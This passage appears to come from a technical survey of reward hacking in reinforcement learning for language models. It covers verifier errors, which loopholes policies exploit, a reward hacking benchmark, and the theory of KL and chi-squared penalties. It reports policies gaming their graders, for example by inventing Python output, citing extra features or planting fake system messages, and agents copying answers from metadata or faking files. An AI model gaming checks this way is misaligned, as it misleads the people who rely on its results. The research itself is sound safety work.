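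Systematic false negatives also caused only a delay, even in an extreme case where the verifier rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo learned to repeat English words in a way that fooled the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic. (A verifier that rejected every possible answer to some problems would teach nothing about them, however long training lasted.)

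Systematic false positives did lasting damage. When the verifier accepted any answer close enough to the right one, it was accepting nearly all wrong answers by about step 50. Every response in a group then earned the same reward, and accuracy stopped improving well short of 90%. Accepting any response that contained the word "Certainly" had a similar effect, but accepting any response that contained "python" drove accuracy almost to zero.

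The two words had different effects because they came with different behaviour. A model can open with "Certainly!" and still do the sum correctly. To get "python" into its responses, the model began writing Python code it couldn't run, then made up the output. Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases. Among phrases that were common at the start, those that tended to appear in worse-than-average answers led to collapse, while those that appeared in better-than-average answers led to a plateau.

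The initial error rate poorly predicted how much final accuracy would suffer. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer creates fewer false positives than accepting them on both sides, but it led to worse final accuracy, probably because it taught the model to overestimate or underestimate.

These errors were artificial. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studied errors closer to those of real reward designs. A model with 4 billion parameters had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an AI agent's action, by citing the features of the situation that decided it. There are ten features and 124,416 possible situations, so a program can determine exactly which features mattered. The true reward combines precision (how many of the cited features mattered) with recall (how fully the explanation covers a minimal set of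 features that settles the decision). The model started at 0.731 and trained for 150 steps on one of several rewards. Where the table gives two values, they come from separate runs.

| Training reward | True reward after training |
| --- | --- |
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Random errors on 5% of features | 0.821 |
| Random errors on 15% of features | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Random errors on 30% of features | 0.641 |
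| Correct decision only | 0.714 |
| Recall only | 0.692 |
| Cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
| AI judge identifies the cited features | 0.865 |

Citing extra features never lowers the reward in the second-to-last row, and the policy exploited this loophole. It went from citing about 6 features to 7.5 in one run and from about 5 to 8.6 in the other. In the first run, the reward on held-out cases ended at 0.940 while the true reward was 0.667. The policy exploited the same loophole in the recall-only reward. The reward for a correct decision failed because nearly every response already had the right decision, so 137 of the 150 steps carried no learning signal.

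The percentages in the noise results measure something different from those of Plesner and colleagues, so the two sets of results can't be compared directly, even though the noise results look much worse. With ten features, a 15% error rate per feature corrupts at least one feature in 80% of responses.

Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the main comparison with different software, models and settings. Training on the reward with the loophole led to a lower true reward than training on the exact one in all ten new runs, and the gap exceeded two standard errors in seven. But the gap was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with about 0.218 in the original experiment, and five attempts to explain why it was smaller failed. The results therefore establish the direction of the effect much better than its size.

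The AI judge did no measurable harm here, though this was a single run. Plesner and colleagues also trained against two AI judges, which predicted whether code would pass its tests. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's score peaked at 0.871, close to the 0.900 peak with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and fell to 0.652 while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct results, but the smaller one also accepted more incorrect results.

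"Good enough" therefore applies to errors that change at random, and perhaps to a strong judge. Plesner and colleagues state that their controlled experiments do not cover persistent blind spots, which caused plateaus and collapse in Egashira and colleagues' experiments.

### Which loopholes training finds

A judge's flaw affects training only if the policy produces responses that trigger it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions in one number, which they call exposure:

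exposure = N · p · f

The expected number of rewards that a pattern receives per training step is N × p × f, where N is the number of responses in the step, p is the share of responses that show the pattern, and f is the share of those that the judge wrongly accepts. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 4% of responses and that the judge wrongly accepts 60% of the time receives about 6 rewards. One that appears in 0.3% and that the judge wrongly accepts 90% of the time receives about 0.7, so the model should learn the first pattern sooner.

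Lyu and colleagues studied 14 patterns, including lone symbols, bare claims that the answer is correct, and fake system messages. The untrained policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, produced them in only 19 of 174,760 responses. Even if the judge accepted every one, the policy would receive less than 0.03 rewards per step from all 14 patterns combined. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in the main experiment, and control runs that started without added patterns showed no exploitation in 300 steps.

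To study exploitation, the researchers had to make the patterns more common, so they added each one to the fine-tuning data at a rate of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4%. They rotated the rates between runs so that a pattern's frequency did not depend on how easily it fooled the judge. Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 runs, which together covered seven different judges. In all 12, the first pattern to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. It was the pattern the judge accepted most often in only 6 of them, and the pattern the policy produced most often in only 2. But exposure was only slightly better than the judge's acceptance rate at separating all the patterns that took hold from those that did not (0.974 against 0.937, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

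A judge's overall accuracy did not predict how safe it was from exploitation. One judge fine-tuned for grading was 97.9% accurate, compared with 93.3% for the model it was built from. But it accepted "{" on 63% of problems, while the original accepted it on 13%. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one of three. Newer judges are not always safer. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted "{" on 84.7% of problems, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted each of the 14 test strings on at most 1.5%.

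Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where few honest answers succeed and GRPO gives each accepted response a larger advantage. The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, which may explain part of the difference. Lyu and colleagues found that blocking the first pattern to take hold gave little protection, because another took hold within 10 or 20 steps of when the first had. The results come from one small policy with planted patterns, so they show which loophole takes hold when several are available, but not how often a policy would find one on its own.

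Zhang studied naturally occurring false positives. MBPP, a widely used set of Python problems, has about 3 tests per problem, and an extended version called MBPP+ adds about 105. Zhang preregistered the main analysis and trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 problems, using the original tests as the reward in five runs and the added tests in another five. The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward during training. But after 400 steps, the models trained on the added tests were only 0.20 points better on held-out problems, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74.

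The policy also did not come to rely on the weak tests. False positives made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. They occurred mostly where Zhang had predicted from 16 solutions per problem sampled before training, and the untrained models already made the same mistakes. The share of false positives did not grow in 800-step runs with two other models either, though for one of them a modest rise could easily have gone undetected. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded false positives from the first model and judged 47.6% to be incorrect programs. Most of the others came from faults in the added tests, such as rejecting correct code.

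### Why some accepted errors grow and others shrink

The formula for the KL-regularised optimum predicts the stable share that Zhang found, because it multiplies the probabilities of two responses with the same reward by the same factor, exp(r/β), which leaves their relative odds unchanged. If the reference policy gives the correct answer 30% of the time and an accepted wrong answer 10% of the time, the correct one stays three times as likely at any β. As β approaches zero, their probabilities approach 75% and 25%.

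Zhang's runs had no KL penalty, however, and actual training doesn't adjust each prompt separately. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, show that the use of one set of parameters for all prompts can make an accepted error grow or shrink. Suppose that the policy gives a certain wrong answer equally often on every prompt, that the verifier accepts it on a share u of them, and that the verifier accepts a share v of all responses. Measured against the average reward, the answer has an advantage of 1 − v where the verifier accepts it and −v where it doesn't. If every prompt influences the others equally, the average push on the answer is

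u(1 − v) − (1 − u)v = u − v

A wrong answer that the verifier accepts on 30% of prompts therefore becomes more common while the overall acceptance rate is below 30%, and less common once the rate rises above it. An answer that the verifier accepts on every prompt keeps becoming more common. The full analysis weights each prompt by how often the policy gives that answer to it and how strongly the prompts influence one another.

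Li and colleagues tested this on a transformer with about 100,000 parameters and 64 multiplication problems. The verifier accepted one wrong answer to each problem. When that answer was different for every problem, the share of accepted responses that were wrong fell from about 13% to 2.5%. When all 64 problems had the same accepted wrong answer, the share ended at 16% on average, but single runs ranged from 2% to 56%. When each problem had its own copy of the model, the number of problems sharing the wrong answer made no difference.

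When repairing a verifier, removing one shared error raised true accuracy by 8 points more than removing the same number of scattered errors, and by 38 points more at a higher learning rate. Li and colleagues suggest that the difference between shared and scattered errors may also explain why studies disagree. The false positives in Zhang's tests are specific to each problem, whereas editing the test file, the exploit that Khalifa, Khan and colleagues studied in *Countdown-Code* (2026), works on every problem. Li and colleagues have not tested this explanation on a full-size language model. It also fits Zhang's results only loosely, because the share of false positives stayed level there but fell in the small transformer.

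### What can reveal an accepted error

The verifier's own feedback can't show which accepted responses are wrong. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* for verifiers that accept every correct response. Suppose the verifier accepts both A and B, but only one is correct. Training runs identically whether the correct one is A or B, so the prompts, responses, rewards and gradients can't reveal which it is. Any adjustment based on these that makes A less likely when it is wrong would also make A less likely when it is correct. The proof doesn't rule out monitoring by a person or a second model, because either can use its own knowledge of what is correct.

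In one language-model experiment, Qwen2-0.5B had to replace a series of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. The model was first trained on a mixture of correct, hint-copying and rejected responses. After GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of its responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

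As a remedy, Moya and colleagues propose checking some accepted responses to see whether they are actually correct. Their method computes the update that would make the known errors less likely, then removes the part that would change the overall acceptance rate, so probability taken from accepted errors has to go to correct responses. Accuracy reached 97.2% when every accepted response was checked and 95.2% when a random quarter were checked.

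Egashira and colleagues tried the simpler remedy of using the exact verifier on some training steps. Using it on one step in ten was enough to prevent most of the plateaus. The "python" run still collapsed at that rate, but it didn't collapse when every second step used the exact verifier. In most cases the policy kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

### The Reward Hacking Benchmark

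These experiments all measure exploitation of the reward used in training. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) instead tested whether 13 finished models, the newest from late 2025, take illegitimate shortcuts on new tasks. The models worked as agents on tasks such as building data pipelines and searching logs, and every task could be solved honestly. An automatic check of the run logs flagged exploits, such as copying answers from a metadata folder or faking a file that a later step needed.

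The most informative comparison is between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share an architecture and pretraining. DeepSeek-AI trained V3 largely on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from the pretrained model. V3 used exploits in 0.6% of cases (95% interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%).

The gap is large, but it can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone because, as Thaman notes, the two models differ in everything that happened after pretraining. V3 also had some reinforcement learning with GRPO, so it isn't a baseline without it. The benchmark doesn't show whether R1-Zero's training rewards contained false positives, so it can't show whether R1-Zero learned its shortcuts from them. Thaman reports a similar gap in all four families of tasks, but V3's rates of 0.4% to 0.8% can't be simple counts, since a single exploit in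 ten six-step tasks would be 1.7%.

Other developers' models show the same tendency. The exploit rate was 0.9% for GPT-4o and 11.8% for o3, which was trained much more heavily to reason through reinforcement learning. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, whose training also included reinforcement learning, had no exploits on the standard tasks and rates of 1.8% and 1.2% respectively on harder versions. When Thaman restricted access to files and tightened the checks, the average exploit rate across all models fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks completed correctly fell only from 83.2% to 82.8%.

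## What can a KL penalty guarantee when the reward is wrong?

Reward models, verifiers and AI judges make errors that a policy can learn to trigger. A KL penalty leaves these errors uncorrected but may limit how much the policy gains from them. Whether it does depends on how the errors are distributed across the reference policy's responses and whether staying close to the reference policy is safe. The theory mostly covers either every policy within a given KL divergence of the reference policy or the best policy for a given penalty coefficient β, so it doesn't account for the training algorithm or critic errors.

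### When the errors are well behaved

Write the proxy reward as the true reward u plus an error e:

r(x, y) = u(x, y) + e(x, y)

If training raises the average proxy reward by 3 points and the average error (proxy reward minus true reward) by 2, the average true reward rises by 1. A guarantee about the true reward therefore needs a limit on how much a policy can raise the average error.

Such a cap exists if the error is sub-Gaussian under the reference policy, meaning that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. Formally, there must be a scale σ such that, for every number t,

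log E_ref[exp(t(e − ē))] ≤ t²σ²/2

where E_ref is an average over the reference policy's responses and ē is their average error.

The cap follows from the formula for the KL-regularised optimum. With β = 1 and any function f in place of the reward, no policy can score higher than log Z, so E_π[f] − KL ≤ log E_ref[exp(f)]. Setting f = t(e − ē), using the definition above and dividing by a positive t gives

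E_π[e] − ē ≤ KL/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 KL)/σ, which gives

E_π[e] − ē ≤ σ √(2 KL)

Mroueh (2024) proved this inequality for the reward itself in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, and the same proof works for the error. If the error has somewhat heavier, sub-gamma tails, the bound gains a term proportional to the KL divergence.

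Suppose σ is 0.5 and the policy is 8 nats from the reference. The average error can have risen by at most 0.5 × √(2 × 8) = 2 points. If the proxy reward has risen by 3 points, the true reward has therefore risen by at least 1, but if the proxy has risen by only 1.5, the true reward may have fallen by as much as 0.5. Developers can measure the proxy reward and the KL divergence, but they can't find σ without some knowledge of the true reward.

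The scale σ can also be much larger than the error's standard deviation. In the three-response example, the reward model overrates C by 6 points and makes no other error. The error's standard deviation is 0.60 under the reference, but the smallest σ that satisfies the definition is about 1.96, because C is rare and its error is far from the average. At β = 0.5 the optimum is 2.21 nats from the reference, so the bound caps the rise in average error at 4.1 points, and the actual rise is 3.5. The proxy reward gains only 1.75 points, less than the cap, so the bound does not rule out the fall in true reward seen in the example.

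Mroueh also derived a curve that resembles the best-of-n law of Gao and colleagues. If the proxy increasingly overestimates the true reward as policies move away from the reference, the true gain is at most σ√(2 KL) − δK, where σ is now the scale of the proxy reward, δ measures the overestimation, and K is the KL divergence of the policy that would be optimal for the true reward. The second term can produce a decline, but only because the derivation assumes this growing overestimation.

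### When the errors are heavy-tailed

Suppose the reference policy gives a certain response with probability 10⁻⁶, and the reward model overrates it by 1,000 points. Another policy gives this response 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference. Its KL divergence is

0.01 log(0.01/10⁻⁶) + 0.99 log 0.99 ≈ 0.08 nats

The policy's average reward is 10 points higher, and the whole increase comes from error in the reward. If the error were sub-Gaussian with σ = 1, its average could rise by at most 0.4 points at this divergence. Rarer responses with larger errors can produce such increases at even smaller divergences. Raising a response's probability from 10⁻⁹ to 0.1% adds 0.013 nats of KL divergence, and it raises the average reward by 100 points if the response's error is 100,000 points.

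A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. In symbols, exp(tx) Pr(X > x) grows without limit for every t > 0. Power laws are heavy-tailed, but normal distributions aren't. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved four theorems about what a KL penalty can do in each case.

Theorem 1 applies to any heavy-tailed distribution Q with a finite mean. For any M and any ε > 0, there is a distribution P with a mean above M and KL(P‖Q) < ε. The proof constructs P by raising the probability of exceeding a high threshold t to c/t, which adds at least about c to the mean because the extra probability lands above t. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) log(1/Pr(X > t)), where X is drawn from Q. Because Q is heavy-tailed, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t increases.

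Theorem 2 covers light-tailed distributions, meaning all those that are not heavy-tailed. If Q is light-tailed, a bound on KL(P‖Q) also bounds the mean of P. As the divergence goes to zero, the mean of P approaches the mean of Q.

Theorem 3 extends the first result to language models that receive one reward for the finished response. If the rewards of the reference policy's responses are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any M and ε there is a policy π with

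E_π[r] > M and KL(π‖π_ref) < ε

Now suppose that the true reward is light-tailed but errors make the proxy heavy-tailed. As a policy's KL divergence from the reference policy goes to zero, its true reward approaches the reference policy's (Theorem 2), but its proxy reward can grow without limit (Theorem 3). Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. Raising β doesn't remove the problem, because the normalising sum Z(x), which averages exp(r/β) over the reference policy's responses, is infinite for every β when r is heavy-tailed.

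Theorem 4 is the favourable case. Suppose the true reward and the error are both light-tailed and are independent of each other, the true reward has no upper limit, and the proxy reward has a continuous distribution. Then the true reward of the optimal policy also grows without limit as the penalty weakens:

E_π⋆[u] → ∞ as β → 0

The formula for π⋆ shows why independence helps. It multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β), which is exp(u/β) × exp(e/β), where u is the true reward and e is the error. If the error is independent of the true reward, the second factor doesn't change the distribution of true reward, so the true reward rises as much as it would with a perfect reward model and the same β. The only drawback is extra KL divergence, because the policy also shifts towards responses with higher error.

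Real reward errors probably aren't independent of true reward, though the first three theorems don't require them to be. Without independence, the average true reward can stay bounded as optimisation increases, even if the error averages zero at every level of true reward. Suppose true rewards follow a standard normal distribution, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 for responses with true rewards between −1 and 1 and is zero for all others. The highest proxy scores then belong mostly to mediocre responses with large errors, so the average true reward approaches a finite limit.

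Kwa and colleagues don't expect every heavy-tailed reward to cause catastrophe. The failing policies are one of many kinds of policy that score well, and training may instead raise both the reward and the KL divergence. They consider the failure more likely when developers hold the KL divergence at a fixed target, because a policy can then increase its reward by making its rare exploits more extreme, without necessarily increasing the divergence. This part of their argument relies on a toy model.

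The same problem arises when optimisation is modelled without KL divergence, as keeping only responses above a reward threshold. Heavy-tailed independent errors again return the average true reward to its starting level, under slightly stronger conditions on the tails. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) extends the favourable theory to an agent that learns over many episodes with a model that can't represent the rewards exactly. This misfit adds a term to the agent's total shortfall that is proportional to the number of episodes and to the square of the misfit. The paper's guarantees also assume light-tailed noise and leave the heavy-tailed case open.

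### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens generated by Llama 7B-chat.

The Pythia scores looked roughly normal, and so did Starling's scores for the Llama text. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous because a few high values could have come from a heavy tail. For the Llama text, the researchers also applied the Hill estimator, which uses the largest observations to estimate how fast a power-law tail falls. If the tail were heavy, the estimate should stabilise as the number of observations used changes, but it didn't.

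Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that maximised Starling's score. The best one had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the Llama model. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the Llama model and gain less than 0.03 points of reward. Catastrophic Goodhart requires the opposite, a large gain in reward at a small divergence.

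This evidence suggests that the error is light-tailed too, since a heavy-tailed error would normally make the whole reward heavy-tailed. But the search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and results from two models may not hold for later ones. If tails are usually light, the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues observed must have another cause. Kwa and colleagues think the cause is dependence between the error and the true quality of a response, because the features that produce large errors may also make responses worse.

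A reward with fixed upper and lower limits rules out catastrophic Goodhart, because no response can have an error of 1,000 or 100,000 points. But it still permits ordinary over-optimisation. In the three-response example, no proxy score exceeds 3, yet the true reward falls well below its starting value. For a verifier that makes only false positives, the error is always 0 or 1, so σ is at most 0.5. With σ = 0.5, the cap σ√(2 KL) reaches 1 at 2 nats. Beyond that it guarantees nothing, because the average error can never rise by more than 1.

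Developers can bound the reward by clipping it, but this may introduce a new error when extreme outcomes matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. If its reward treats every loss beyond a certain size as equal, the agent has no extra reason to avoid the largest ones.

### Staying close to an imitation

So far we have assumed that the reference policy is safe to return to. In practice it is a network that imitates text written by people, and people may trust the writers more than they trust the network. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) asked whether a policy that stays close to an imitation also stays close to the person imitated.

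A policy can have a small KL divergence from an imitation of a person and still be far from the person, even when the imitation is a close one. Suppose a person never takes a certain action, while the imitation takes it 1% of the time. The divergence from the person to the imitation, which imitation training minimises, is only 0.01 nats. If a policy takes the action 10% of the time, the divergence from the policy to the imitation is 0.14 nats, but the divergence from the policy to the person is infinite, because the person never takes that action.

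The imitation model gives the action some probability because its training data don't rule out the person ever taking it. In unfamiliar situations, a careful imitator has to give many such actions some probability, and reinforcement learning can then amplify whichever one earns the most reward.

Cohen and colleagues made this precise for an ideal imitator that uses Solomonoff induction, a form of Bayesian prediction over every computable hypothesis about how the person behaves. A hypothesis whose shortest program is L bits long starts with a weight proportional to 2⁻ᴸ, so simpler hypotheses get more weight. The imitator updates the weights by Bayes' rule after each observation.

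Their main theorem concerns an unprecedented event, meaning one that has not occurred anywhere in the history so far. Once it happens, there is a policy that achieves nearly the highest possible reward and still has a small KL divergence from the imitator. The limit on that divergence depends on the sum

Δ = d + K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ)

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for something, U is the reward function, E is the event, v is the target reward, ξ is the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far, and d is a small constant.

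The proof pairs every hypothesis about the person with a modified one in which the person behaves as before until E happens, then pursues reward. The modification adds at most Δ bits to the program, so the new hypothesis has at least 2^−Δ of the original's weight. Because E has never happened, both hypotheses have made identical predictions, and the data hasn't changed their relative weight. The imitator therefore assigns the reward-seeking behaviour a probability of at least 2^−Δ. A policy that switches entirely to this behaviour has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most Δ log 2 nats. If Δ were 100 bits, the total for the rest of the agent's life would be at most about 69 nats.

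The amount of training data does not appear in this limit. More data makes simple unprecedented events harder to find, which raises K(E), but only extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions after training on enormous datasets.

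They don't conclude that KL divergence is the wrong measure. Keeping the KL divergence finite rules out any action that is impossible under the reference. Limiting the total variation distance instead gives worse results. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. Under such a limit, only the actions that maximise the proxy reward become more likely, even if the reference is the trusted person.

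### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation to see whether any of this happens in a real network. Mixtral-8x7B, a language model without instruction training, played the student and served as the reference policy. After each student reply, a small sentiment model scored the reply's positivity between 0 and 1, and the agent received that score as a reward. These rewards were summed over each 256-token conversation.

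The researchers used PPO but replaced the usual penalty with a hard limit on the KL divergence over the whole conversation. They ran three experiments with a limit of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because the agent had learned too little.

The agents learned to leave the teacher's lines empty. The student then tended to reply with empty lines too, which scored 0.5 because they were neutral. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few empty lines. After those, Mixtral assigned high probability to more empty lines, so producing them added almost no divergence. Agents allowed 20 nats of KL divergence also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the conversation.

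A policy with a KL divergence of 10 nats from the reference can always do something that the reference does in only about 1 in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations includes a teacher who repeatedly gives no reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent is further from real human conversation than from Mixtral.

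GPT-3.5-turbo rated the original model's teaching better than the 10-nat agents' in 84.7% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat agents' in 88.7%. When conversations were longer but the total divergence limit was the same, the 10-nat agents produced empty lines about as often as in the shorter conversations, and the 20-nat agents produced them more often, although the divergence per token was lower. Behaviour can therefore change completely even when the divergence per token is small.

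The experiment supports the theory's claim that a trained network gives simple but unhuman behaviour enough probability for reinforcement learning to exploit, but it doesn't show that the best ways to earn reward are generally simple, because silence is a simple policy under any reward.

The theorem describes a system that nobody can build, because Solomonoff induction is not computable. Cohen and colleagues cite an argument by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that neural networks generalise well because they approximate Solomonoff induction's preference for short programs. That argument is a reason to take the theorem seriously, but it doesn't give a figure in nats for any real model. The theorem proves only that a bad policy exists within the KL limit, and a weak training algorithm may never find it.

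### Using a pessimistic imitator

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the reference policy instead of the penalty. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages over its hypotheses. Their pessimistic imitator keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses and gives each action its lowest probability under any of them. If an action has a probability of 0%, 1% and 5% under three plausible hypotheses, the ordinary imitator gives it some positive probability, but the pessimistic one gives it 0%.

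The guarantee holds if the set contains the correct hypothesis about the person, which it does with high probability when the imitator keeps enough hypotheses. The pessimistic probability of an action is then never higher than the person's probability of taking it. So a policy within b nats of the pessimistic imitator is also within b nats of the person, which isn't guaranteed with an ordinary imitator.

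The pessimistic probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a person for help with probability equal to the shortfall. These requests become rarer over time (the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite), but an agent in an unfamiliar situation may have no permitted action.

Nobody knows how to compute this imitator for a large model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate the set of hypotheses. They hesitate to endorse this where mistakes could be catastrophic, because the group might lack the one hypothesis that would rule out a dangerous action.

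### Penalising the chi-squared divergence

Another option is to keep the reference policy and use a measure that charges more for making rare responses common. KL divergence averages the logarithm of π/π_ref, which grows slowly. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

χ²(π‖π_ref) = E_π[π/π_ref] − 1

The table compares the two for rare responses from the heavy-tailed example and for best-of-n sampling, where Mroueh gives the chi-squared divergence as (n − 1)²/(2n − 1).

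| Change to the reference policy | KL (nats) | χ² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raise one response from 10⁻⁶ to 1% | 0.08 | 100 |
| Raise one response from 10⁻⁹ to 0.1% | 0.013 | 1,000 |
| Take the best of 1,000 responses | 5.9 | 499 |

Both changes to a single response produce a much smaller KL divergence than best-of-n does, but the second produces the largest chi-squared divergence of the three.

The corresponding limit on error follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

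E_π[e] − ē = E_ref[(π/π_ref − 1)(e − ē)] ≤ s √χ²

where s is the standard deviation of the error under the reference policy. This limit requires only a finite variance, so it covers many heavy-tailed errors. If the response with probability 10⁻⁶ and an error of 1,000 is the only one with an error, s is 1 and the limit is √100 = 10 points, exactly the rise in the example.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, used the same idea to guarantee a minimum true reward. They start from a proxy whose correlation with the true reward, over the reference policy's behaviour, is some positive number ρ. Let G be the gain in true reward and G_proxy the gain in proxy reward, each measured in standard deviations under the reference policy. Then

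G ≥ (1/ρ) [G_proxy − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)]

This follows because the standardised proxy equals ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times a remainder uncorrelated with it. The remainder can rise by at most √χ², so the rest of the proxy's gain must come from the true reward. With ρ = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a chi-squared divergence of 1.5, the true reward rises by at least 0.33 standard deviations. If the same proxy gain requires a divergence of 3, the formula no longer guarantees any improvement in the true reward.

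The result assumes only that the reference policy gives nonzero probability to everything the new policy might do. If the reference policy rarely does what the new policy often does, the result still holds, but the chi-squared divergence is large and the guarantee is weak. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that there is a policy for which the right-hand side is positive.

For agents that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues penalise changes in how often the agent reaches each situation and takes each action there, not just changes in how it chooses actions in each situation. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, small changes in insulin doses led to very different blood sugar levels. For chatbots that write a single response, the two penalties are equivalent.

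Their experiments support applying the penalty to situations and actions together more strongly than they support switching from KL to chi-squared. In the diabetes simulation, a KL penalty on actions alone gave a median true reward of −73,400, no better than the reference policy's −72,600. Applying the KL penalty to situations and actions together raised the median to −48,900, and switching that penalty to chi-squared raised it only slightly more, to −47,600. In their RLHF experiment, the best chi-squared penalty reached 16.94 and the best KL penalty 16.81, a difference within the variation between runs. The reference policy scored 16.37, and a policy trained without a penalty scored 9.16.

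### What preference data can cover

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, studied a reward model that learns from a fixed set of comparisons between the reference policy's responses. They measure how well such data cover a policy by

C(π) = E_π[π/π_ref] = 1 + χ²(π‖π_ref)

A policy that always gives one response has a coverage coefficient of 1/p, where p is the reference policy's probability of that response. The coefficient is 2 if that probability is 50% and 100 if it is 1%. A high coefficient means the data contain little information about the responses the policy gives.

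χPO modifies DPO by replacing log z, where z = π/π_ref, with z + log z, which amounts to penalising both the KL and χ² divergences. With n comparisons and a suitable β, its shortfall compared with any policy π′ is at most proportional to √(C(π′)/n). C(π′) is small when the data cover π′ well, so χPO does nearly as well as every well-covered policy, even if the data cover other policies badly. The known guarantees for DPO and for RLHF with a KL penalty depend instead on the worst-covered policy that the model could represent.

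The difference comes from how much each penalty lets the probability of a single response increase. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the KL optimum can multiply a response's probability by up to about exp(R/β), while the χPO optimum can multiply it by at most about 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these factors are about 22,000 and 11.

Huang and colleagues illustrate this with four responses. With 100 comparisons, their example has a familiar response with probability 0.5 and true reward 0.5, and two rare responses with probability 0.005 each, one with a true reward of 1 and the other 0. The fourth response has the remaining probability and a true reward of 0. There is a 13% chance that neither rare response appears in the data, and the reward model may then score the bad one 1 and the good one 0.

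At β = 0.1, the KL optimum gives the bad response 60% of the time, and its average true reward is 0.20, below the reference policy's 0.26. The χPO optimum gives the bad response 3% of the time and the familiar one 93%, for an average of 0.47. A larger β can raise the KL optimum's average, but never above about 0.42, because a penalty strong enough to suppress the bad response also keeps too much probability on the fourth response.

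On the Reddit summarisation task, χPO was mainly useful because it was less sensitive than DPO to the training settings. Huang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and used GPT-4o to compare its summaries with a baseline. In the standard set-up, with one pass over the data and β = 0.05, χPO won 56.5% of comparisons and DPO won 55.8%, which is too close to separate them. After four passes, χPO won 48.0% and DPO won 38.0%. With one pass and β = 0.005, χPO won 50.6% and DPO won 14.7%.

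The guarantee assumes that rewards have known limits, that the model can represent the optimal policy, and that the reference gives every response some probability. It also assumes that people's choices follow a standard model in which each response has a single score. For more general preferences, Huang and colleagues prove that no method can achieve this kind of guarantee. The best β depends on the coverage of the policy one hopes to match, and that coverage is unknown in advance.

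The 2026 paper *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* considers the Rényi divergences, a family that includes log(1 + χ²). With a Rényi penalty, the optimal policy reweights the reference policy by a truncated power of the reward instead of an exponential, which limits the influence of extreme scores.

### The exact trade-off between reward and KL divergence

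The bound σ√(2 KL) also limits how much proxy reward a policy can gain, but it is only a ceiling. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, found the exact gain. Start from r = β log(π⋆/π_ref) + β log Z, average it once over the optimal policy's responses and once over the reference policy's, and subtract:

E_π⋆[r] − E_ref[r] = β [KL(π⋆‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π⋆)]

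In the three-response example with β = 1, the two divergences are 0.30 and 0.20, and their sum of 0.50 matches the rise in proxy reward from 0.32 to 0.82. Varying β traces a frontier, the highest proxy reward any policy can reach at each KL divergence.

When the reference policy's rewards are normally distributed, the two divergences are equal and the formula gives exactly σ√(2 KL). Reward growth with √KL is therefore a special case of the formula, although Monteiro Paes and colleagues present the formula as disproving the earlier belief in such growth.

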